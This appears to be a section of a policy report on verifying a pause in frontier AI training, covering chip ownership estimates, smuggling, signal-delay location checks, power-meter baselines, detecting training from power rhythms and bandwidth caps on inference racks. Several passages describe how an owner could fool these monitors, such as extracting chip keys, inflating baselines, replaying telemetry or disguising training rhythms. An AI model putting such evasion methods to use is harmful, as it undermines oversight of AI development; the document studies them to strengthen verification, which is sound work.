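China is a harder case because it has its own chip industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new AI computing power there, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports stopped. Epoch relies on outside analysts' estimates of Huawei's output. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably limits Chinese production more than a shortage of processors does, but Chinese memory makers are expanding. TSMC's records can't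 cover chips made entirely in China, so an agreement would need equivalent records from Chinese factories, as well as inspectors who could check them.

Beijing would have a similar worry about Google. Google designs its TPUs and uses them itself, so a verifier couldn't check its declaration against sales to an outside customer. Epoch estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. A Chinese verifier would have to narrow that range using records from TSMC and from Broadcom, the American company that arranges the chips' production. It would also have to trust that neither company had helped an American customer hide anything.

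### The world's chips at the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data, write that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and that Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million have other owners.

The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The figure for chips traced to known owners also fits this unit. Epoch AI estimates that five American "hyperscalers" (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 14.3 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data puts CoreWeave at about 850,000 and xAI at about 550,000, so the seven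 companies together own about 15.7 million.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share | Equal to how many 90-day reference clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | 71% | 45 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.2% | 2.7 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| China | 1.12 | 5.5% | 3.5 |
| Others | 3.36 | 17% | 10.5 |

Inspectors count physical chips, so the account would have to list chips by model and convert them to H100-equivalents only at the end. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which can differ from its real performance.

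The last column shows each holding divided by 320,000 H100-equivalents, the number that would finish the reference run in 90 days. That number is 1.6% of the world's stock, so an account of the stock with a larger error can't rule out the run, even if it is otherwise sound. For a one-year pause, the limit on error is 0.4% of the stock, or 0.16% if the cheat trains at the faster rate from the previous section.

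Public estimates are much less accurate than this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded a correction of around a million H100-equivalents, because the model hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This accounting error was three times the size of the reference cluster.

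Epoch's total is also a count of sales, so it leaves out several parts of the balance. It doesn't subtract retired chips, although Epoch thinks they are few compared with recent sales. It excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory, which totaled $21 billion at the end of 2025. Many of the chips it includes weren't running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. That leaves 4 to 8 million in transit, in storage or waiting for a building with power.

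Matching chips to buildings is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers 15% of the stock, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. The public may know who owns the other 17 million, but not where they are.

These are the latest complete figures, but they are already old. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 46 million by the end of September 2026, and a reference cluster would be 0.7% of it. A registry that opens a year later has more chips to find and, unless the reference run grows as fast as the stock, must find a larger share of them.

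### Unknown owners and hidden chips

Epoch has no complete breakdown of the 3.36 million. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of this computing power. Much of it may belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which national governments promote and private companies usually own. Nvidia says such projects provided 15% of its data center revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Tesla has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. These owners are not necessarily hiding anything, and many would fill in a declaration if a law required one.

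Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It isn't very reassuring, because a cluster that size would be three times as large as the reference cluster. The bound also depends on known owners keeping their chips where they are supposed to be. A hyperscaler with several million chips could lose track of 100,000, or pretend to, and those chips would still count as traced in a table of owners.

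Manufacturers could improve these figures quickly. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data gives estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell figures alone differ by 460,000 chips, or more than a million H100-equivalents. The chief executive's numbers are rounded too, but Nvidia presumably has the exact ones, along with invoices, warranty claims and the names of its direct customers.

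CoreWeave is an example of how closely chips can be counted from public documents alone. As a listed company, it publishes its power capacity and, for some years, its number of chips. It had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024. From its power capacity and Nvidia's sales mix, Epoch estimates that it owned about 520,000 a year later, including chips awaiting installation, with a 90% range from 507,000 to 534,000. Even this careful estimate of an unusually open company has a range 27,000 chips wide. Serial numbers would give an exact count without any modeling.

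Unlike a researcher or a manufacturer, a government can order server assemblers to hand over their delivery lists, compare customs declarations with arrivals, and check whether a company claims tax relief on hardware it hasn't declared. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs to require companies to identify their customers, or do something similar, to learn how buyers get around its existing rules. The rival government would still need access to the original records, not just a summary, to believe the results of these checks.

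### Resale and chips sold before the registry

The hardest chips to find are those sold before a registry existed. Shavit warned in 2023 that makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of such chips and that governments might be unable to locate some of them, but expected these chips to matter less as newer ones replaced them. That holds if production continues under monitoring. If the parties stop making chips altogether, no newer chips will replace the old ones, and those that governments can't locate will remain as important as they were when the pause began.

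Smuggling can leave a large number of chips unaccounted for. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is twice the size of the reference cluster, and these chips are in addition to the 1.12 million in the table. Epoch assumes that none of them came from sales credited to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so most are probably among the 3.36 million with other owners.

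Epoch made this estimate in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch discounts some of these allegations, then assumes that the known cases are about a quarter of the real total, though anything from 10% to 80% seems plausible. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each one sells. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their similar results are encouraging, but both methods rely on guesses about activity that people were trying to hide.

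The individual cases suggest which registry entries would have helped. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. According to the indictment, that company had nowhere to store or use the quantities it ordered. Requiring buyers to name the building before delivery, and having someone check it, would have made this much harder.

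Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the closest real example so far of chip imports that don't match the chips accounted for. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch converts the missing 50,000 into about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the reference run in under nine months. Nobody has proved where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows that none of them reached China. Comparing imports with inventory showed that something was wrong at one company, which the world totals could not do.

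A treaty would also have to make it safe to declare smuggled chips. Otherwise, a Chinese company that bought them might hide them, because declaring them would mean admitting to a purchase that the United States considers illegal. An amnesty for any chips declared by a fixed date would remove that reason for hiding them, but it would also reward companies that bought from smugglers.

### Checking location by signal delay

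A registry entry only records where a chip is supposed to be. A verifier can check this remotely by timing a signal. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Each chip has a different key, so the signature identifies the chip. The delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the chip can't appear closer than it is.

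Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server works well against smuggling over long distances. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Johor in Malaysia, so a chip that had been moved there couldn't answer a server in Johor in less than 17 milliseconds. The method works badly within a city, because moving a chip to a building 20 km away adds only about 0.13 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in the network and in the chip's own response time can easily hide. Putting the trusted server inside the data center would reduce the variation from the network, but somebody would then have to make sure the owner doesn't move the server along with the chips.

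The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. An owner has the hardware for years and can attack it in a laboratory. If the owner extracts the key, it can put a copy in a small, cheap device that stays in the declared building and answers every request on time with a valid signature, while the real chip is used elsewhere. Only someone who opens the rack can then find out that the chip is gone.

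How much key extraction matters depends on what it costs per chip. Nvidia earned an average of $25,000 per Hopper chip, and at that price 320,000 H100s cost $8 billion. Extracting all their keys at $1,000 each would add only 4%. A design flaw that exposed every key at once would make extraction even cheaper per chip. Designers therefore need to make each extraction slow and expensive, and to keep no master copy of the keys that a spy could steal. The test doesn't work on older chips that lack suitable security hardware or on chips that are switched off, so an inspector has to count those by hand.

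### Who uses the chips, and for what

A large change in who controls computing may not show up in even an exact list of chip owners and locations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies rented nearly all of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with around 300,000 H100-equivalents. This transferred almost a full reference cluster from one frontier developer to another without moving any chips, so the chip balance would have shown no change. A registry can deal with this by recording tenants as well as owners and tracking any subletting.

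Chip accounting can't record what a tenant's programs do. A large company could train a prohibited model while keeping every chip at its declared address with its key intact, and every chip would still be accounted for.

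## Idle clusters and power records

A pause is easiest to verify when the chips aren't running, but an owner might call a cluster "paused" in any of four conditions: the chips have power but no work to do, they are switched off, inspectors have disconnected the power and data cables and sealed the connections, or technicians have taken the cluster apart and put the chips in storage. Training stops in every case, but some of these conditions are much easier to check and much slower to reverse than others.

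### Four conditions of a paused cluster

The table describes a site with 100,000 H100s, which would take about 9.5 months to complete the reference run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Its breakout time is those 9.5 months plus the restart time. The restart times are rough estimates.

| Condition | Evidence | Time to restart | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered but idle | Continuous power readings that match a known idle level | Minutes | Lost use of the chips, and electricity for idling |
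| Switched off | Power readings near zero, cameras, a chip count | Hours to days | Lost use of the chips |
| Disconnected and sealed | Unbroken seals on power feeds and data cables, cameras, a chip count | Days to weeks | Lost use of the chips, and harder maintenance |
| Dismantled | A chip count in guarded storage, or a witness to the chips' destruction | Weeks to months, or never | Lost use of the chips, and the price of rebuilding or replacing the cluster |

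At a site of this size, restarting is a small part of the breakout time. It matters more for an owner with a million H100s, who could finish the reference run in 29 days. If that owner first had to spend three months reassembling the cluster, the breakout time would be four times as long. CoreWeave's installation times for new hardware suggest that reassembly could take from a few weeks to three months. Restart time also matters if a developer stopped a run partway and saved the weights. If 90% of the reference run were already complete, 100,000 H100s could finish it in another month.

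A broken seal on a power feed shows that someone reconnected the equipment, even if the cameras failed and the owner later switched everything off again. The seal does little to delay reconnection, since anyone can cut it. When idle chips start working, a higher power reading may be the only immediate sign.

Chips are harder to track when they are switched off. A rack of switched-off chips draws no power, and neither does an empty rack, so an owner could move the chips to an undeclared building without changing the power reading at the old one. Remote location checks don't work on chips without power, so someone has to count them on site. Scher and Thiergart point out that, unlike most other verification methods, counting chips and installing cameras could start as soon as inspectors have access to a data center.

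The owner of an idle cluster loses far more from not using the chips than from the electricity they draw. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion, or $500 million a year if the owner writes them off over five years. Keeping them idle might take 20 MW, which costs about $10 million a year at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Owners who have already agreed not to use their chips therefore give up little by switching them off, and the verifier gets much better evidence. The main reason to refuse would be wanting to restart quickly.

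### The power-off clause

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft agreement, as Koopmanschap and Barten summarize it, the owner must power off any hardware whose use the verifier can't adequately check, and the verifier then continuously confirms that it isn't operating. The verifier doesn't have to prove that the hardware is being used for training, so the rule covers cases for which there may be no good technical method, such as an old chip without secure hardware or a program that the owner refuses to explain.

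Continuous monitoring matters because an owner with a million H100s could finish the reference run between two monthly inspections. A permanent meter or a camera pointed at a sealed breaker covers the time between inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting a facility down completely as the last resort, and expect it to work even where every other form of monitoring leaves doubts. This depends on gathering the chips in monitored facilities, where the operator can cut the power from a single point. They say a treaty would try to avoid shutdowns because better ways to check what chips are doing would let permitted work continue, which would make governments more willing to join.

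A rival could also abuse the clause. If the verifier alone decides what evidence is adequate, it could claim to be unconvinced and shut down a competitor's inference business. The parties would need to agree beforehand on what evidence is enough to keep a cluster running and who settles disputes.

### Power baselines and where the meters go

A power baseline is a record of a site's normal electricity use that the verifier compares with later readings. It is useful only if it matches each reading to what the chips were doing at the time. The verifier could record several weeks of ordinary operation, then ask the owner to turn everything off, leave everything idle, run inference at several levels of demand, and finally run a training job of known size. The record should also include the weather, the cooling settings and the number of chips in each hall. These tests have to take place before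 the pause begins, because a large training job would violate the pause even if it were run only for calibration.

The owner has a reason to inflate the baseline. If a site really idles at 20 MW but the owner runs extra equipment to raise the baseline to 30 MW, the 10 MW difference can later power about 10,000 H100s. Those chips would need almost eight years to complete the reference run, but ten sites with equally inflated baselines could together finish it in 9.5 months.

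A meter at the grid connection records all the power the site draws from the grid and is easy to guard. Meters on each building or hall can measure the computers' power use separately from that of the offices and cooling plant. Rack meters can show that a single supposedly idle rack has started working, a change of perhaps 30 kW that would be too small to notice in the total for a 100 MW site. With 32 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips would need about 3,100 rack meters, and someone would have to install, calibrate and protect each one from tampering.

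A grid meter is not enough if the site has its own generators, because gas turbines could supply the whole load while the grid meter reads zero. The verifier needs the full balance:

site consumption = grid imports + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − exports

A site is fully metered only if every term in its power balance has a meter and inspectors have checked that no other cable enters the building. Inspectors can check the turbine readings against fuel deliveries.

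Cooling complicates the comparison with the baseline. The same computing load needs more electricity for cooling on a hot day, and the cooling plant responds to a change in load only after a delay. If cooling and power conversion add 20% to the computers' draw in winter and 30% in summer, computers using 75 MW would produce a site reading of 90 MW in winter and 97.5 MW in summer. The 7.5 MW difference is enough to power thousands of chips, so the verifier should meter the computers separately. It can still use the cooling readings as a cross-check, because all the electricity the chips use becomes heat that the site has to remove. Infrared satellites look for the same heat.

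### What a chip draws when idle and when busy

Idle chips draw a good deal of power, and the amount varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a single Nvidia A100. It drew 62.9 W before any program had started. Immediately after a heavy job, its power draw was 96.2 W, which fell to 76.5 W as the chip settled. With a program loaded and data in memory, the lowest reading was 73.4 W. A verifier can't determine from a power meter which of these idle states the chip is in, so it has to accept the whole range as idle.

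*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a second study by the same three researchers (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), reports that an A100 at full load draws about 370 W. An idle A100 therefore uses 17% to 26% as much power as a busy one. These figures are for one older GPU model, and newer servers may idle differently.

Power records distinguish training from inference less clearly than the difference in energy use suggests. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, explain that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because working out how to adjust the weights takes twice as much computation as producing the output. But a chip that switches from inference to training mostly processes less text per second, and its power draw doesn't triple. Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements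 from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which inference drew less power than training. The size of the gap depends on the type of inference, because reading a long prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units busier than generating a reply does, and so draws more power.

### Readings at a 100 MW site

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a 100 MW site would hold about 100,000. The table estimates its meter readings. The idle figures scale up the A100 measurements. The inference and training figures use the proportions from Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, where inference uses on average half the power available for computing, and training alternates between all of it and about 70%. The figure for a site that is off includes power for lighting, security and the verifier's own equipment.

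| Condition of the site | Average reading | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Below 0.5 MW | Flat |
| Idle | 17–26 MW | Nearly flat |
| Inference | About 61 MW, and far more at busy times | Rises and falls with demand |
| Training | About 92 MW | Swings between 77 and 100 MW about once a second |

A reading near zero is strong evidence against training. If all of the 0.5 MW went to computing, it could run about 500 H100s, which would need almost 160 years to complete the reference run. Even if the meter missed 1 MW, that would power only 1,000 H100s, and the run would take 79 years. To finish within a year, a cheater would have to hide that much power use at each of about a hundred such sites and link them together.

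An idle reading is weaker evidence, because the owner can keep the chips in their lowest idle state and use the remaining allowance for hidden work. The share of a chip's capacity that could be hidden in this way follows from the A100 study by Kimpson and colleagues:

hidden share = ΔP / (e × F)

A chip that appears idle could secretly run at a share of its full speed equal to ΔP/(eF), where ΔP is the width of the idle power range, e is the energy each hidden operation needs, and F is the number of operations a second at full speed. For the A100, ΔP is 41.2 W with an allowance for meter error, and F is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The lowest measured energy per operation was 0.51 trillionths of a joule, which gives a hidden share of 26%, but that was for multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. In part of a real language model, operations took at least 2.53 trillionths of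 a joule, and at that minimum the hidden share is 5.2%. If the same percentages held for H100s, 100,000 supposedly idle chips could finish the reference run in about six years, so this gap in verification matters only in a long pause.

High power readings are weak evidence of training, because heavy inference could also average 92 MW. An average of about 60 MW could come from inference on every chip, or from training on half of them while the rest are idle. In the second case, the 50,000 H100s in training would finish the reference run in 19 months.

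Even an exact record of a site's energy use wouldn't show how much computing it did. In the A100 experiments, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of 25. Most of that range came from the number format, since 8-bit arithmetic uses much less energy than 32-bit. Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that consumed the same total energy, one that did only the declared work and one that included extra work. The extra work reached 41% of what the chip could have done in its declared 16-bit format. It was filler arithmetic, but it involved about as many operations as a real training run would get out of the same chip. Their theoretical limit is 116%, which is above 100% because the hidden work could use the faster 8-bit format.

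The verifier can lower this limit with more information. If it can rerun the declared work and measure its energy use, the limit falls from 116% to 34%. If it can also assume that the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations in the experiment, the limit falls to 7.1%, and ruling out the lowest idle states lowers it to 5.9%. At 5.9%, the reference run would take 100,000 H100s more than five years. But the drop to 34% requires knowing the chip's clock speed, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage and use less energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use, and without one, rerunning the work leaves the limit at around 100%.

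All these limits also assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm. If the verifier can confirm it another way, and the work uses all of the chips' capacity, none is left for a hidden run, however uncertain the energy figures are.

### Telling training from inference by its rhythm

Average power readings can't distinguish training from heavy inference, so several researchers have looked at how power changes from moment to moment. Because the chips in a large training run all exchange results at the same time, their power drops together by about 30% after each round of calculation. At the 100 MW site, the load would swing by 23 MW roughly once a second.

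Inference requests arrive at random at many separate groups of chips, so the groups' power use does not rise and fall together. Each group's power may fluctuate a lot, but the fluctuations partly cancel out. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the power of a single inference system typically varies by 40% of its peak, but the total power of a thousand independent systems at the 100 MW site varies by only about 1 MW.

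Searching for one fixed rhythm works badly because the pace of a training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. A conventional search detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

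The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. A billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes could therefore show that a site is off, but it records too rarely for this method to work.

A data center may have an innocent reason for using batteries that hide swings in power draw from the meter, because grid operators want data centers to smooth their loads. The verifier can put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm as the swings to cancel them.

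A regular rhythm in power use isn't proof of training. Inference on a large batch of documents can repeat the same steps at a steady pace, and the A100's own power controller produces a cycle of about two and a half seconds. Small permitted training jobs have a rhythm too, and it doesn't show how large a job is. The method would also miss training outside the range of speeds it searches. The biggest caveat is that Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data center. Their model of training power uses published measurements, but they built the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against real readings.

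Measurements close to the chip have been tested only on a small scale. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work. Software that learned from these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the weights. Memory speed limits that step, so the current drops briefly, which does not happen during inference.

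Rahman and Tajdari used sensors built into the chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and a few other quantities once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. These readings cost nothing to collect and don't expose the owner's code or data. But they pass through software that the owner controls, so an owner could replace them with readings recorded earlier during inference. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs tamper-proof hardware to guarantee the readings. A clamp on a cable, by contrast, can be owned and guarded by the verifier.

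### When the owner wants to mislead the verifier

High accuracy on cooperative workloads is weak evidence that a detector will work against an owner who chooses workloads to defeat it. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds, improving the disguises and the detector in turn. The original detector recognized between 6% and 96% of the first disguised training jobs, depending on the disguise. After learning from examples of a disguise, the detector caught it every time. But in the last round, when the evader knew how the detector worked, the detector caught between 43% and 87% of training under disguises it had not learned from.

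Gargiulo and Kulp found the same weakness with their current sensor. Their detector caught at least 99% of training under three unfamiliar disguises but only 48% to 88% under a fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised this to at least 98%. However, they designed the rule after seeing which disguise had worked, and a verifier may not see the disguise beforehand.

These disguises slow training, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Hiding a large run may also be harder than hiding work on a single chip, because the chips have to communicate. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. However, they used at most eight chips in one machine, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

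A verifier can also avoid having to predict disguises by recording the work that the owner is allowed to do and treating anything else as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with a detector that learned only from recordings of inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds.

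The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is good for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, as they would in a large training run. Kimpson used a small model and didn't let the evader adapt to the detector, so the 99.9% figure is probably optimistic too.

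This approach depends on an accurate baseline, and a dishonest owner's best opportunity to cheat may come while the verifier is recording it. If the inspectors forget to record idle chips, they will notice the mistake because the monitor will raise an alarm almost whenever a chip is idle. But if the owner secretly runs training during the recording, the monitor can later fail to flag training. In one test, it missed one kind of hidden training completely after ordinary training made up only about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level. The verifier can test a monitor by running a known training job, but this monitor would have passed because it still detected ordinary training. Inspectors therefore need to control what runs during the baseline recording, which requires more access to the owner's software than a clamp on a cable otherwise would.

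Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm of training at the level of a whole site. Most failed, but the most effective escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. When the verifier combined a whole day's recordings, it caught 87% of the runs using this disguise, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Almost all of the remaining runs would have escaped that test however long it continued. In an experiment with a very small model, the disguise also meant that training took 93% more computing to get the same result. If that held at the frontier, the reference run on 100,000 H100s would take 18 months instead of 9.5.

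In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that identifying a cluster's work from its power use would be difficult if a well-resourced government was trying to prevent it, but thought it might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could record examples of each kind of work. Experiments since then have gone better than they expected, but the researchers invented most of the disguises themselves, and a government could spend far more on finding new ones. Baker and colleagues include power sensors among their six layers of verification, partly because the verifier can add them to existing data centers, but they expect owners to be able to get around the sensors until there has been much more research and hostile testing. For now, power records are enough to verify that a cluster is off, but a cluster that is serving customers needs other evidence as well.

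## Keeping inference clusters physically unable to train

If AI services keep running through a pause, most of the world's AI chips stay on. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers what happens if rivals don't trust the monitoring of those chips. The rivals might have to show each other every job or switch the chips off. Engineers could instead rebuild data centers so that they still serve customers but can train only very slowly. The verifier could then check cables, memory and chip designs without reading anyone's code or conversations.

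### What training has to move and store

AI chips sit in racks, which are cabinets of servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips with very fast links between them. A large data center joins its racks with two networks. The frontend network carries prompts and replies, and occasionally a model being loaded onto the chips. The much faster backend network is used mainly for training. After each training step, the racks use it to combine their gradients, which are lists of small corrections with one entry for every weight in the model.

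A gradient therefore has as many entries as the model has weights, also called parameters. For a model with a trillion weights, that is 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte per entry, and training produces a new gradient every few seconds. Inference sends much less data. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limiting this traffic, estimates that a busy rack reads at most 450,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and writes about 100,000. At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 megabytes (MB) in and 0.4 MB out each second.

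Training also needs more memory. Running a model requires storing its weights and some temporary data for each conversation. Training also requires storing the gradients and running averages of past corrections. This comes to 8 to 16 bytes per weight, compared with about one byte for the weights of a finished model. Lucid Computing estimates that Anthropic's Fable has 6 trillion weights. A model of that size takes up 6 TB, which fits in the 13.5 TB of high-bandwidth memory in one NVL72 rack. Training it would take 48 to 96 TB, or four to eight racks, and a model ten times larger would need 36 to 71 racks. A single rack that can run a frontier model therefore can't train one without constantly exchanging data with other racks.

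### Removing one network and capping the other

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified pause between the United States and China, includes physically removing the backend network. That would not be enough by itself. Rough estimates put the backend at about 4 TB per second for each rack and the frontend at about 1 TB per second, so a 1 TB gradient could still cross the frontend in about a second. The verifier has to limit the frontend too, to a speed that is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients.

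Suppose the limit is 10 MB per second for each rack. The gradient of a trillion-parameter model then takes

10¹² bytes / 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours

If the calculations for one training step take 10 seconds, ordinary training becomes about 10,000 times slower. A run that normally takes 90 days would take almost 2,500 years.

A slow cable stays slow whatever software the owner installs, whereas the owner can reset a limit that exists only in software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) uses network cables as an example of this kind of assurance, because their limited capacity holds even when somebody violates the security rules. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody adds a second cable or a wireless link.

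Customers who only exchange text with a model would hardly notice the limit. Video is harder to accommodate. If one video stream needs 5 megabits per second, a rack limited to 10 megabytes per second can send only 16 streams at once. AI agents that watch a computer screen have the same problem with incoming data. Racks for such services might need a higher limit and another check that they aren't training.

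The limit also conflicts with the way the industry is building inference systems. Reading a prompt mostly takes fast arithmetic, while writing the reply depends on memory speed. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, several hardware partnerships between December 2025 and July 2026 put these two phases on different machines. AMD and Cerebras, for example, plan to have an AMD rack read the prompts and a Cerebras machine write the replies. The first machine has to send the second the data it computed from the prompt. If that data takes up 30 kilobytes per token, a prompt of 100,000 tokens produces 3 gigabytes (GB), which would take five minutes to transfer at 10 MB per second. Operators would have to keep both phases inside one rack, or inspectors would have to allow small groups of connected racks, which would also be more useful for training.

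### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing combines a bandwidth limit with two other restrictions. The operator divides the data center into "pods", each just large enough to run the biggest permitted model (one NVL72 rack in the worked example). Each pod gets a connection of 1 gigabit per second in each direction, or 125 MB per second, which is 12.5 times the limit above. The company chose this figure to leave room for images, which it expects to need up to 60 MB per second. A router sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, so the operator can't reliably pass half-finished training work between particular pods.

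The verifier and the owner would develop the routers together. If neither trusts the other's network limiters, each could build one, and all traffic would have to pass through both. Cameras, sealed server cases and surprise inspections would protect the equipment. Developers would also have to change their software, because a pod may only receive requests and return answers. If a model wants to search the web or run a program, a computer outside the pod has to do it and send back the result as a new request. Lucid Computing considers this the most burdensome requirement for developers, though it expects ordinary services to need only modest changes.

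Lucid Computing claims that these restrictions would make it at least 350 times slower to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate of Fable's size. Its central estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 times slower. These figures need some caution because the company has an interest in the design's success, says that nobody has yet built it or tried to defeat it, and used Anthropic's Claude to generate the appendix containing the calculations. It plans a first test version in the coming months.

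The main calculation is simple enough to check. It assumes that an operator splits the oversized model into 16 parts, so each token of training text has to cross between parts 30 times, 15 on the way forward and 15 on the way back. Each crossing carries about 8 kilobytes after compression, and the router finds a suitable pod only once in 16 attempts. The limit on the connection therefore allows

125,000,000 / (30 × 8,192 × 16) ≈ 32 tokens per second per pod

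Lucid Computing puts the speed of an unrestricted pod at 12,000 tokens per second, about 370 times faster than a restricted one. Lucid assumes that a rack peaks at 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and reaches 40% of that in training. This peak appears to be twice too high for ordinary training. Epoch AI counts a chip of this generation as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and an H100 does roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so a rack of 72 chips should peak at about 360 × 10¹⁵. The higher figure is probably the one chip makers quote for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero, a shortcut that ordinary training can't use. With the lower peak, an unrestricted pod processes 6,000 tokens per second, and the slowdown falls from 370 times to about 185.

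The correction makes less difference than it seems. The network limits training speed in a restricted cluster, however fast the chips are, so a secret run would take just as long. Slower chips also process prompts more slowly, so a verifier could halve the limit on the connection without affecting customers, which would restore the original slowdown.

Lucid Computing's example run is about 10²⁷ FLOP, the same size as the reference run. The table shows how long the run would take with and without the restrictions, using the corrected chip speed and the company's assumptions in favor of a cheater. The times without restrictions are about half those given earlier for the same number of chips, because the company assumes 8-bit arithmetic.

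| Pods | H100-equivalents | Time without restrictions | Time with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 79,000 | 6 months | 93 years |
| 10,000 | 1.8 million | 8 days | 4 years |
| 28,000 | 5 million | 3 days | 18 months |

The last row is about the size of Google's holdings at the end of 2025. Even on these assumptions, an owner that large could finish the run during a pause of two years or more. But it would have to take all its chips away from paying customers for 18 months, which would be very hard to hide. The restrictions make the run infeasible for a smaller company.

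The protection also depends on who assigns the pods to the routers. If the operator can choose, random routing loses its effect, and Lucid Computing's estimate of the slowdown drops to as little as 25-fold. An owner with 5 million H100-equivalents could then finish in about five weeks. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly.

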